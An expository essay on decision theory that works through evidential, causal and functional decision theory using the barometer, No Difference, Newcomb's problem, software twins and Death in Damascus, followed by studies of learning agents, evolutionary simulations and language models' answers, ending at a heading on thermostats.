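# Optimisers, causal structure and decision theory: eight cases

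## What it means to choose, to cause and to suppose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The usual answer is that it should pick the available act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is an average of how good its possible outcomes are, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists all use some form of this method, but they disagree about what "if the agent performs the act" means.

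The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the problem with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whatever he does. The probability of an outcome has to depend on the act, but there is more than one kind of dependence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

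An optimiser is a system that makes some outcomes more likely because they rank higher by a standard it applies. A person comparing flats is an optimiser, and so is a chess program. The recipe above is the simplest design for such a system. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one act, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the recipe doesn't specify which acts the procedure could have selected or what would have followed from them. The optimiser ranks outcomes as if it were outside the world, but its selection is also an event in the world and has causes.

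In everyday choices this double role causes no problems. It matters in eight stranger cases: a predictor who has already acted, a thermostat that masks its own effects, a device that grants wishes by selecting outcomes, a time machine, a particle collider supposedly sabotaged from the future, boxes with transparent sides, an oracle, and acts ruled out in advance. We can analyse them all with the same few tools, which a barometer is enough to introduce.

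### A barometer and a storm

When atmospheric pressure drops, the needle of a barometer falls, and soon afterwards a storm tends to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces the example to Richard Jeffrey in 1969. Its causal graph has three variables and two arrows, one from pressure to needle and one from pressure to storm. An arrow means, roughly, that changing the first variable would affect the second even if the other variables in the graph were held fixed. There is no arrow between needle and storm because they go together only through their shared cause.

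Suppose pressure is low on 20 days in 100. On a low-pressure day, the needle reads low with probability 0.9 and a storm breaks with probability 0.9. On any other day, each of these has probability 0.1. The first column of figures below shows the results over 100 days.

| Needle and weather | Days in 100 | On learning that the needle reads high | On turning the needle to high by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
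| Low, storm | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, no storm | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| High, storm | 9 | 12 | 26 |
| High, no storm | 65 | 88 | 74 |

Conditioning means revising probabilities on the supposition that something is in fact so. The probability of a storm given a high needle is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a high needle:

P(storm | high) = P(storm and high) / P(high) = 9/74, or about 0.12.

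The probability of a storm is 0.26 without any information about the needle and 17/26, about 0.65, given a low needle, so a low needle is good evidence of a storm.

Turning the needle by hand is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow into that variable and leaves the others in place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with an operator called "do". Here P(storm | do(high)) is 0.26, the same as the probability of a storm before anyone touched the instrument.

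Not every free act counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the atmospheric pressure and then freely sets a barometer's needle to match. The needle and the storm stay correlated, even though the needle doesn't cause the storm. The philosopher James Woodward therefore requires that whatever sets the variable be its only cause, not affect the outcome by another route (such as a placebo effect in a drug trial), share no cause with the outcome, and leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

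The imaging function serves a similar purpose without needing a graph. A "world" is a complete way things might be. For each world and each act, the imaging function gives the probabilities of what would happen there if the agent performed the act. On each of the 17 days with a low needle and a storm, the storm would still have come if someone had turned the needle up that morning, so the function moves that day to "high, storm". Treating all 100 days this way produces the last column of the table. Imaging keeps all 100 days, whereas conditioning discards the 26 on which the needle reads low and scales up the remaining 74.

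English marks the difference by grammatical mood. The indicative "If the needle is high, there will probably be no storm" is good reasoning, but the subjunctive "If the needle were high, there would be no storm" wrongly implies that a barometer's needle affects the weather.

How to fill in the function is partly disputed. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that it must hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, citing an observation credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Before the toss, the bet had a 50% chance of winning. Yet "if you had taken the bet, you would have won" seems plainly true, not just 50% likely, because taking the bet would not have affected the coin.

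### Three ways to score an act

Write D(w) for how desirable a world w is, and P for the agent's probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. It scores an act A by averaging desirability over probabilities conditioned on A:

V(A) = sum over worlds w of P(w | A) × D(w).

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would bring about the best results in expectation. At each world, it takes the desirability of what A would bring about there, then averages over the worlds using the agent's present probabilities:

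U(A) = sum over worlds w of P(w) × [sum over worlds v of would_A(w)(v) × D(v)].

Here would_A(w)(v), the imaging function, is the probability at world w that v would result if the agent did A. Some causal decision theorists use Pearl's operator instead and average D(w) over P(w | do(A)).

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow sorts other versions by how much they assume about what would happen if an act were chosen. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper assumed that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed only a fact about what the chances would be, and Howard Sobel and James Joyce did not assume even that. The weaker assumptions help when there is no fact about which outcome an act would have. Suppose someone asks $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about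 how the coin would land, then "you would win" and "you would lose" both have probability zero, and the simplest formula values the bet at nothing, the same as declining it, even though taking it would lose you at least $99. Where the stronger assumptions hold, the formulas generally agree.

Functional decision theory (FDT) came later. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. In the notation above:

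F(A) = sum over worlds w of P(w | do(my procedure outputs A)) × D(w).

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. It also makes little sense to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. Both displays depend on the same mathematical function, a relationship Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and we can imagine one in a different colour while the other stays pink. FDT therefore replaces CDT's intervention on the physical act with an intervention on the function, which also changes everything that computes or models that function.

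The three formulas give the same numbers when an act is correlated only with what it causes. Most choices are close enough to this case that people can make them without picking a decision theory.

### No Difference

Gallow's example No Difference is a simple case in which EDT and CDT disagree. A chooser can take either the left box, Lefty, or the right box, Righty. Yesterday a predictor put $100 in each box if it expected her to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected her to take Righty. She is certain that the prediction is accurate.

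There are four worlds to consider. Write P(L) and P(R) for her probabilities of taking Lefty and taking Righty, and let desirability be dollars.

| World | Her probability | What Lefty would get her there | What Righty would get her there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in each box, she takes Lefty | P(L) | 100 | 100 |
| $100 in each box, she takes Righty | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 in each box, she takes Lefty | 0 | 10 | 10 |
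| $10 in each box, she takes Righty | P(R) | 10 | 10 |

Under EDT, conditioning on Lefty leaves only the first world with any probability, so V(Lefty) = 100. Conditioning on Righty leaves only the fourth, so V(Righty) = 10. A follower of EDT must take Lefty.

For CDT, read down the last two columns, which are identical. Her act would not change what is in the boxes, so both acts get the same score:

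U(Lefty) = U(Righty) = 100 × P(L) + 10 × P(R).

At even odds that is 55 for each act. If she leans towards Lefty and puts P(L) at 0.9, it rises to 91 for each. Her leaning is evidence about the boxes, so it changes how much she expects to get, but the expected values of the acts stay equal. Under CDT she may take either.

Under FDT, the answer depends on how the predictor works, which Gallow's description leaves open. If the predictor ran or studied a model of her reasoning, its prediction depends on the same function as her act. Setting the output to Lefty puts $100 in the boxes and setting it to Righty puts in $10, so F gives 100 and 10, as EDT does. If the predictor instead went by some outward sign, such as a gene that happens to go with reaching left, the contents do not depend on the function, and FDT scores the two acts equally, as CDT does. The gene story is strained, given the predictor's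 perfect accuracy, but both stories involve the same probabilities, and FDT is the only one of the three theories whose scores differ between them.

### Managing the news

Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". Someone who follows EDT picks Lefty to get good news about the boxes, though picking it doesn't affect them. Gallow thinks the pull towards Lefty comes from an illusion. The chooser controls what it is reasonable for her to believe about the money, and she mistakes this for control over the money.

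His remedy is to consider the choice from the viewpoint of a friend who can see inside the boxes. If both hold $100, or both hold $10, the friend has no reason to hope she takes Lefty. The preference for Lefty looks worse if there is a fee, because a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 to take it. With $100 in both boxes, the friend would see her pay $90 for Lefty when she could have had the same amount from the box on the right for free.

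Evidentialists have a strong reply, which the barometer illustrates. Someone who dreads storms is not relieved after pushing the needle up with his own finger, because he knows why it is high and the reading is no longer evidence for him. Perhaps the same holds for acts in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through the case of Cheryl, who has an undetectable potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana, which she enjoys, and likely to get a migraine, which she hates 20 times as much as she likes the banana. The probabilities are the same as in the barometer case, with the banana in place of the low needle and the migraine in place of the storm. Conditioning on her choice gives eating the banana a score of 1 − 20 × 0.65, about −12, and abstaining a score of −2.4, so under simple EDT she abstains. Treating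 her choice as an intervention gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she eats it.

But if Cheryl thinks of her choice as an intervention, she will not believe that the deficiency causes it. Her causal picture then has no arrow from the deficiency to her choice, so conditioning and intervening give the same numbers, and EDT lets her have the banana. The encyclopedia suggests that Huw Price's 1986 defence of EDT can be read this way. Ellery Eells argued similarly in 1984 that enough self-knowledge keeps a follower of EDT from managing the news.

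This works for Cheryl because nothing forces her to think that the correlation would survive her deliberating. In No Difference, the chooser does have to think so, because she is certain that the prediction matches whatever she does. If she believed that her choice was independent of the predictor's evidence, she would have to give up that certainty. Here the evidentialist has to defend taking Lefty outright, and the obvious defence is that people who take Lefty leave with $100 and people who take Righty leave with $10. The causalist replies that the people who took Lefty had more money in their boxes before they chose. The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in the field, but there one of the options has a real cost.

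Yudkowsky and Soares support the objection to EDT with a case in which self-knowledge does not help. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter explains these conditions. Given the letter, paying means no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing means termites and a loss of $1,000,000. So a follower of EDT pays, even if she already knows what kind of person she is. Paying does not make her house any safer; it only makes her someone who gets such letters when there are no termites. A follower of CDT or FDT refuses. This case is harder for the evidentialist than No Difference, where she loses nothing by taking Lefty.

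### Supposing what has no probability

Another limit of conditioning is that P(w | A) is undefined when P(A) is zero, because P(A) is the denominator. If the barometer's needle has rusted at low and everyone knows it, none of the 100 days has a high needle. There are then no days to keep and scale up, so "the probability of a storm given a high needle" has no value. The probability of a storm under an intervention is still defined, and would be 0.26 if somebody forced the needle to high with pliers.

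This is awkward for an optimiser, because it has to evaluate acts before rejecting them. Soares and Fallenstein observe that, under a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world, every act but one has probability zero. The EDT formula in Yudkowsky and Soares leaves such acts out. As a result, someone who is certain that she will take a $1 bill rather than a $100 bill has only one act left to score, and takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this odd result to Wolfgang Spohn.

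Assuming that nobody is ever quite certain of what she will do makes the fraction defined again, but its value may be no use for choosing. Suppose that a cosmic ray might, with tiny probability, strike the chooser's brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and that a victim of such a strike must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is otherwise sure to take the $1, she takes the $100 only in worlds where the ray has hit her. Conditioning therefore values taking the $100 at 100 − 1,000 = −900 dollars and taking the $1 at 1, so she takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. Intervention leaves the probability of a strike unchanged, so the $100 comes out ahead by $99.

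Both answers are calculated correctly. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, she probably had a reason; Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a stranger nearby might be buying $1 bills for $1,000. If she *were* to take it on an ordinary day, she would just be poorer. The less probable the act, the more the conditional probability reflects whatever unusual circumstance would explain it.

Intervention has its own difficulty, since someone must supply the causal graph or the imaging function, and the probabilities alone do not determine either. The difficulty is greater for FDT. If a procedure outputs Lefty on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs Righty is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and there is no satisfactory account of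 how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that working out from observation and experiment which things depend on a function's output is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Programs that predict themselves face this problem directly.

Before applying any of the formulas to a case, we have to specify what the optimiser can change, what its choice is only evidence for, and which futures the set-up excludes. In No Difference, the chooser can change which box she carries away, and her choice is evidence about the money in it. The set-up excludes the two middle rows of the table, where the prediction is wrong. EDT never uses those rows, but CDT does. To score Lefty in the world where she takes Righty and finds $10, CDT uses a world she is certain is not actual, the one that would result if she took Lefty instead. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether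 a good method of choosing may rely on such worlds. The question becomes more pressing when the laws of nature, a time loop or an oracle's report excludes them.

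## Newcomb's problem: a predictor who has already acted

Picking the box that brings good news costs $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, whereas it cost nothing in No Difference. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969.

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor studied her and guessed which she would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. It has been right in 99% of past games. The player knows all this, but she doesn't know what the predictor guessed. (Versions in which she can see into both boxes, or has a report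 from the future, raise further questions.)

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

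*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) draws the causal graph with four variables. Arrows run from the player's disposition (the way she reasons about choices) to her act and to the prediction, and from each of those to the payoff. No arrow joins the act to the prediction. They are correlated because they share a cause, as the barometer's needle and the storm do.

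### The calculations

Under EDT, she conditions on each act in turn. Supposing that she takes one box makes it 99% probable that the predictor foresaw this and filled it. Supposing that she takes both makes it 99% probable that the opaque box is empty:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Under CDT, she uses her present probability that the opaque box is full, whatever it may be, for both acts. Call it f:

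U(one box) = 1,000,000 × f

U(both) = 1,000,000 × f + 1,000.

For every value of f, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than from taking one. A player who is sure she will take both sets f at 0.01, so she expects $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from both. If she is instead sure she will take one, she sets f at 0.99, and the amounts are $990,000 and $991,000. She then expects to be much richer, but under CDT she should still take both boxes.

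The disagreement doesn't require an uncanny predictor. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, whichever act the player chooses. EDT then scores one-boxing at 1,000,000 × r and two-boxing at 1,000,000 × (1 − r) + 1,000. One-boxing wins if

2,000,000 × r > 1,001,000, which means r > 0.5005.

EDT therefore favours taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 51%, taking one box scores 510,000 and taking both scores 491,000. Many people could predict a close friend that well. The threshold is low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

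As in No Difference, FDT's advice depends on how the predictor works. If it scanned the player's brain and worked out how she reasons, the scores are again 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so she takes one. If it only looked up her age and education, she takes both. Most people who write about the problem have something like the scan in mind, which is why FDT is known as a one-boxing theory.

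### Dominance and "why ain'cha rich?"

The case for taking both boxes is what decision theorists call a dominance argument, and it doesn't depend on probabilities. If the opaque box is full, taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better either way, so she should do it.

But the student who decided not to study for his exam also used a dominance argument. Dominance reasoning is reliable only if the act makes no difference to which case obtains, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about what sort of difference matters. Causalists say the student goes wrong because studying helps cause a pass, whereas the player's choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. Evidentialists say the reasoning fails whenever the act changes how probable each case is, and the player's choice changes that a great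 deal.

Gallow's example of a friend who can see into the boxes supports the causalist. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that the chooser takes both boxes. The evidentialist can reply that the same friend, before looking, would be happier to hear that she had taken only one.

One-boxers also argue from results, with the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group.

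| Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 1 person gets nothing | 99 people get $1,000 each |
| Average for the group | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers leave with 90 times as much as the two-boxers. A theory of rational choice seems to have little point if its followers can expect to do so badly.

The causalist replies that the comparison is unfair because the two groups faced different boxes. Two-boxers did better than one-boxers both among people whose opaque box was full and among those whose opaque box was empty. The 99 poor two-boxers are poor because the predictor put nothing in their opaque boxes before they chose, and any of them who had taken only that box would have gone home with nothing. On this view, one-boxers tend to be richer because the predictor rewards people for being predictably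 unreasonable.

Both sides accept every number in the table. The causalist compares people within a row, because the player's choice can't move her to the other row. The evidentialist compares the column averages, because the player doesn't know which row she is in and her choice is the best evidence she has. The fact that one-boxers win more on average doesn't settle which comparison a chooser should make, although it makes the causalist's position uncomfortable.

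The two sides agree about what to do before the predictor has finished gathering its information. Simon Burgess treats this as a separate stage of the problem, in which a firm commitment to one-boxing can cause the predictor to put in the million. A follower of CDT would therefore willingly sign a contract, before the brain scan, to forfeit $2,000 if she later took both boxes. Topper counts this against CDT, since its followers have to pay to remove their own options, whereas followers of FDT get the same benefit for free. Rewriting her own decision rule only partly solves the problem for the follower of CDT, because she has a causal reason to become a one-boxer for predictions made after the rewrite but not for earlier ones.

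None of this need trouble a causalist. Having bound oneself in advance can be useful, as can having a reputation for a bad temper. But it doesn't follow that someone who faces the problem without having bound herself should act as if she had.

### The software twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the problem without a predictor. A deterministic AI system wants money for itself and does not care about anyone else, including copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each must either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself.

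The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's table, with "the twin sends" in place of "the predictor expected one box". A system that takes the $1,000 is $1,000 better off whatever its twin does, so CDT recommends taking it. But the twins run the same program on the same inputs, so they will do the same thing. If both send, each gets $1,000,000, and if both take, each gets $1,000, so EDT and FDT recommend sending.

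Carlsmith thinks that each twin can "control" what the other does. If one twin wants certain words on the other's distant whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. The two boards will match, however whimsical the writer tries to be. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, similarly suggests that an agent might treat exact copies of itself as entirely under its "logical control".

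No signal passes between the rooms. If a technician reached in and wiped one board, the other would stay as it was, so there is no influence if we test for it by intervening on the physical act. Changing the program from outside, however, would change both boards. The twin can decide what to write, for its own reasons, while being certain that the same words are appearing on the other board. That ability is certainly useful when a million dollars is at stake, though whether it deserves to be called control is partly a question about the word.

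One objection is that control normally runs in one direction, as when a driver controls a car. But whatever gives the first twin control over the second also gives the second control over the first. Defenders of the idea usually answer that the program controls both machines. This answer works if the program makes the choice, but a causalist can say that the chooser is one particular machine, in one room, and that it controls only its own marker.

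Determinism causes another problem. Suppose the program in fact takes the $1,000. Then, given the program and its inputs, the "if" clause is impossible in both "if this twin had sent the money, the other would have sent it too" and "if this twin had sent the money, the other would still have taken the $1,000". Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the first conditional, so the defender of logical control faces the same unsolved problem of counterpossibles as FDT.

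Real copies are rarely perfect. Topper considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each get 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If the other player matches one's own choice with probability 0.8, then under FDT the expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and that of defecting is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. Cooperating is better only if the probability of a match is above 0.75. The calculation is easy once that probability is given, but it is much less clear how similar two different programs have to be before one should treat the other's choice as depending on one's own. *Embedded Agency* describes the general difficulty as having "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world".

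### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the player's opinion about what she will do changes how much money she expects, but never changes CDT's advice. In a case that Gibbard and Harper published in 1976, the player's opinion does change the advice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes it as follows. Death will come for a man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen the city where he predicts the man will be.

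Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and suppose the man is certain that Death's prediction is right. His probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo then equals his probability that he will go there. Under CDT, he holds that probability fixed while calculating the expected value of going to each city.

| His probability of going to Aleppo | CDT's score for Aleppo | CDT's score for Damascus |
|---|---|---|
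| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |

If he is leaning towards Aleppo, Damascus scores higher under CDT. If he then starts leaning towards Damascus, Aleppo scores higher. His leaning is stable only at even odds, where the two cities score the same and he has no reason to pick either.

EDT and FDT give stable but not very helpful advice. EDT conditions on each city, and FDT sets his procedure's output to each. Death is certain either way, so both cities score 0. If Death can predict only the odds with which he will choose, and not the choice itself, he can toss a coin and survive half the time.

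A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the chooser is confident of making it. In CDT's terms, neither city is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because the player expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes whichever choice she is confident she will make. Some philosophers, called ratificationists, hold that only ratifiable decisions are rational, and others deny it.

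Ratifiability isn't sufficient for rational choice, because a plainly worse option can be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give the example of a game against an opponent who follows the same policy. Both players get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable. Always choosing B yields half as much but is also ratifiable, because a player who expects the other to choose B has no reason to switch alone. A third ratifiable policy is to choose A with probability 1/3, which yields only 2/3 on average.

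### What learning agents do

Bell and colleagues studied what an agent would learn to do by trial and error, which none of the theories so far addresses. Their agent was a common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the reward that follows each act and comes to favour the act with the highest estimate. They placed it in what they call a Newcomblike decision process. In an ordinary learning problem, the reward depends on the situation and the act. Here it can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each act.

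The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose an engineer has the car choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, and the careful days probably turn out better. But if the company then makes every car careful, drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The experiment is right about the effect of driving carefully on a single day, but wrong about the effect of making that the policy.

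In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. One-boxing then yields 10p on average, and two-boxing yields 10p + 5. The policy as a whole yields

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is greatest when the agent always takes one box. But at any given p, the learner finds that two-boxing pays 5 more. It shifts towards two-boxing, p falls, both averages fall with it, and the gap of 5 remains. The learner ends up with 5 per round when it could have had 10.

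Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, and it comes to take the acts with the highest estimates, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, so the learner can't settle on the best policy. However, a learner that stops experimenting may get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer collects the evidence that two-boxing pays more.

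They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner, a standard design, takes whichever act currently looks best, apart from occasional experiments. It never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on a policy. A "softmax" learner does better. It gives every act some probability, with more for acts that look better. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. The softmax learner reliably found this policy in simulations, as long as its randomness faded slowly enough.

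Even softmax fails in some games. Bell and colleagues construct a three-act game whose only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, but a learner that gets close to that policy tends to move away again. They prove that a large class of learners will almost surely never converge to it. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner, if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. They have no proof for that game, but in their runs the epsilon-greedy learner kept changing which move it played most, at longer and longer intervals.

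Whether trial and error favours CDT depends on details of the set-up. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing would earn the learner $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, so it would learn to take one box. An earlier abstract, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), reports that simple learners in its version of Newcomb's problem learned the act with the highest expected utility. A learner that assigns values to whole policies instead of single acts also tends to end up acting as EDT recommends.

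The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose goal is to get a high score from an overseer. The agent's behaviour depends on both the decision theory it uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to evaluate the act. An overseer who scored acts by CDT would give two-boxing the higher score, even if two-boxers kept finding the opaque box empty.

### An evolutionary contest

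Topper simulated evolution to try to settle the argument about who ends up rich. The main contest was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 10, 1 and 4. A population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and followers of FDT. The defectors stand in for CDT, which always recommends defecting in a single round. Before each game, every player got a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. After 100 rounds of random pairings, high scorers were more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die.

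A follower of FDT cooperates when the signal indicates that the opponent is another follower of FDT, and otherwise defects. In the first generation, this earned an average of 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT went on to take over the population. It also took over when defectors started with a large majority, although this needed random mutation to produce enough followers of FDT to find one another. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defected and did no better than CDT. FDT also spread in a transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem.

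The simulation did not include EDT, so it can't show that FDT is better than EDT. Its case against CDT is another form of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Agents that follow FDT prosper because others can recognise them and treat them well, and no causalist denies that an agent benefits from being recognisable as that kind of player. A creature with no decision theory would have done equally well in the first generation if it cooperated whenever the signal matched its own type. The simulation does add evidence that the advantage doesn't need near-perfect prediction, since with these payoffs a signal that was right about 65% of the time was enough.

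### What language models answer

Newcomb's problem presumably appears many times in language models' training text, so the models' answers are harder to interpret than a simple learner's. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a study of how language models handle Newcomb-like questions. According to the blog post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the study found that models that reasoned better about decision theory, and more capable models in general, were more likely to favour one-boxing.

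Later tests gave similar results. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported the finding in its title, but cautioned that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons and that the wording of the question might matter. Pilot results also suggested that models cooperate with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma less often than they one-box, although the two problems have much the same structure. If further tests confirm this, some of the one-boxing may be a remembered answer to a famous puzzle. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 problems and found that the responses supported EDT 84% of the time on average. The models also scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT, so part of their apparent preference for EDT may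 come from being bad at working out what CDT recommends.

The newer benchmark DTBench separates skill from opinion. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for attitudes, such as whether to one-box, and don't count towards the score. Anthropic lists the skill questions as one of three parts of a Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well models reason about questions whose answers are hard to check.

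*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses Newcomb-like questions to measure how similar two models are, based on how often they choose the same answers. The measure is part of a study of whether information about similarity makes models cooperate. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Agreement on a questionnaire is much less than the perfect match between Carlsmith's twins, but an experimenter can measure it.

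### Imposing a theory on a population

Much of the argument so far has been about which theory does better, without agreement on what "better" means. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often declare a winner without naming a measure, and proposes scoring a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it, for example through education. This intervention sets the theory people follow instead of the act they perform.

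Sjölander first proves that CDT always does at least as well as EDT when people's beliefs are accurate wherever their theory relies on them, and when the theory affects their utility only through what they do. This follows because, as Sjölander defines them, each theory prescribes a single act for the whole population, and CDT prescribes the act that would have the best average effect if everyone did it.

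A third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does better still. It requires each agent to maximise their own utility instead of the population's average. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%, everyone smokes under CDT, but only the 60% smoke under personal decision theory. This advantage assumes that each person knows exactly how smoking would affect them, and real smokers don't know this.

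Newcomb's problem breaks one of the conditions, because a predictor may be able to detect which theory a player follows and fill the boxes accordingly. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes. EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching everyone CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. With the usual prizes, the difference in average winnings is

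score of CDT − score of EDT = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ,

so CDT wins only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor reads brains and stays 99% accurate after the reform, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by $979,000. If it goes by age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000, however accurate the predictor was before the reform. Between these extremes, the best theory may be one that tells people to two-box with a certain probability.

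The measure therefore doesn't settle Newcomb's problem in favour of either CDT or EDT, but it is not neutral. Evidentialists have reason to object to the case of age and sex, where people who already follow EDT may be far richer than people who already follow CDT. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument was about people like them, but Sjölander's measure ignores their wealth because teaching more people EDT would not make those people richer. An evidentialist would rather compare the existing followers of each theory, and would need a reason to accept a causal test of EDT, since EDT rejects such tests.

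Sjölander does not assess FDT, but it would probably do well. It recommends taking one box when the predictor responds to how people reason and two boxes when it doesn't, so it would match the winner in both extreme cases. This is unsurprising because, under FDT, agents already choose as if they were setting something very close to the variable that the policy-maker sets.

Causalists can accept the policy-maker's calculation and still take both boxes. A government that expects brain-reading predictors has a good causal reason to raise its citizens as one-boxers, because the upbringing comes before the scan. A citizen whose upbringing failed and who now stands in front of the boxes faces a different choice from the government's, because the scan has already happened.

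## The thermostat: a controller that hides its own effects

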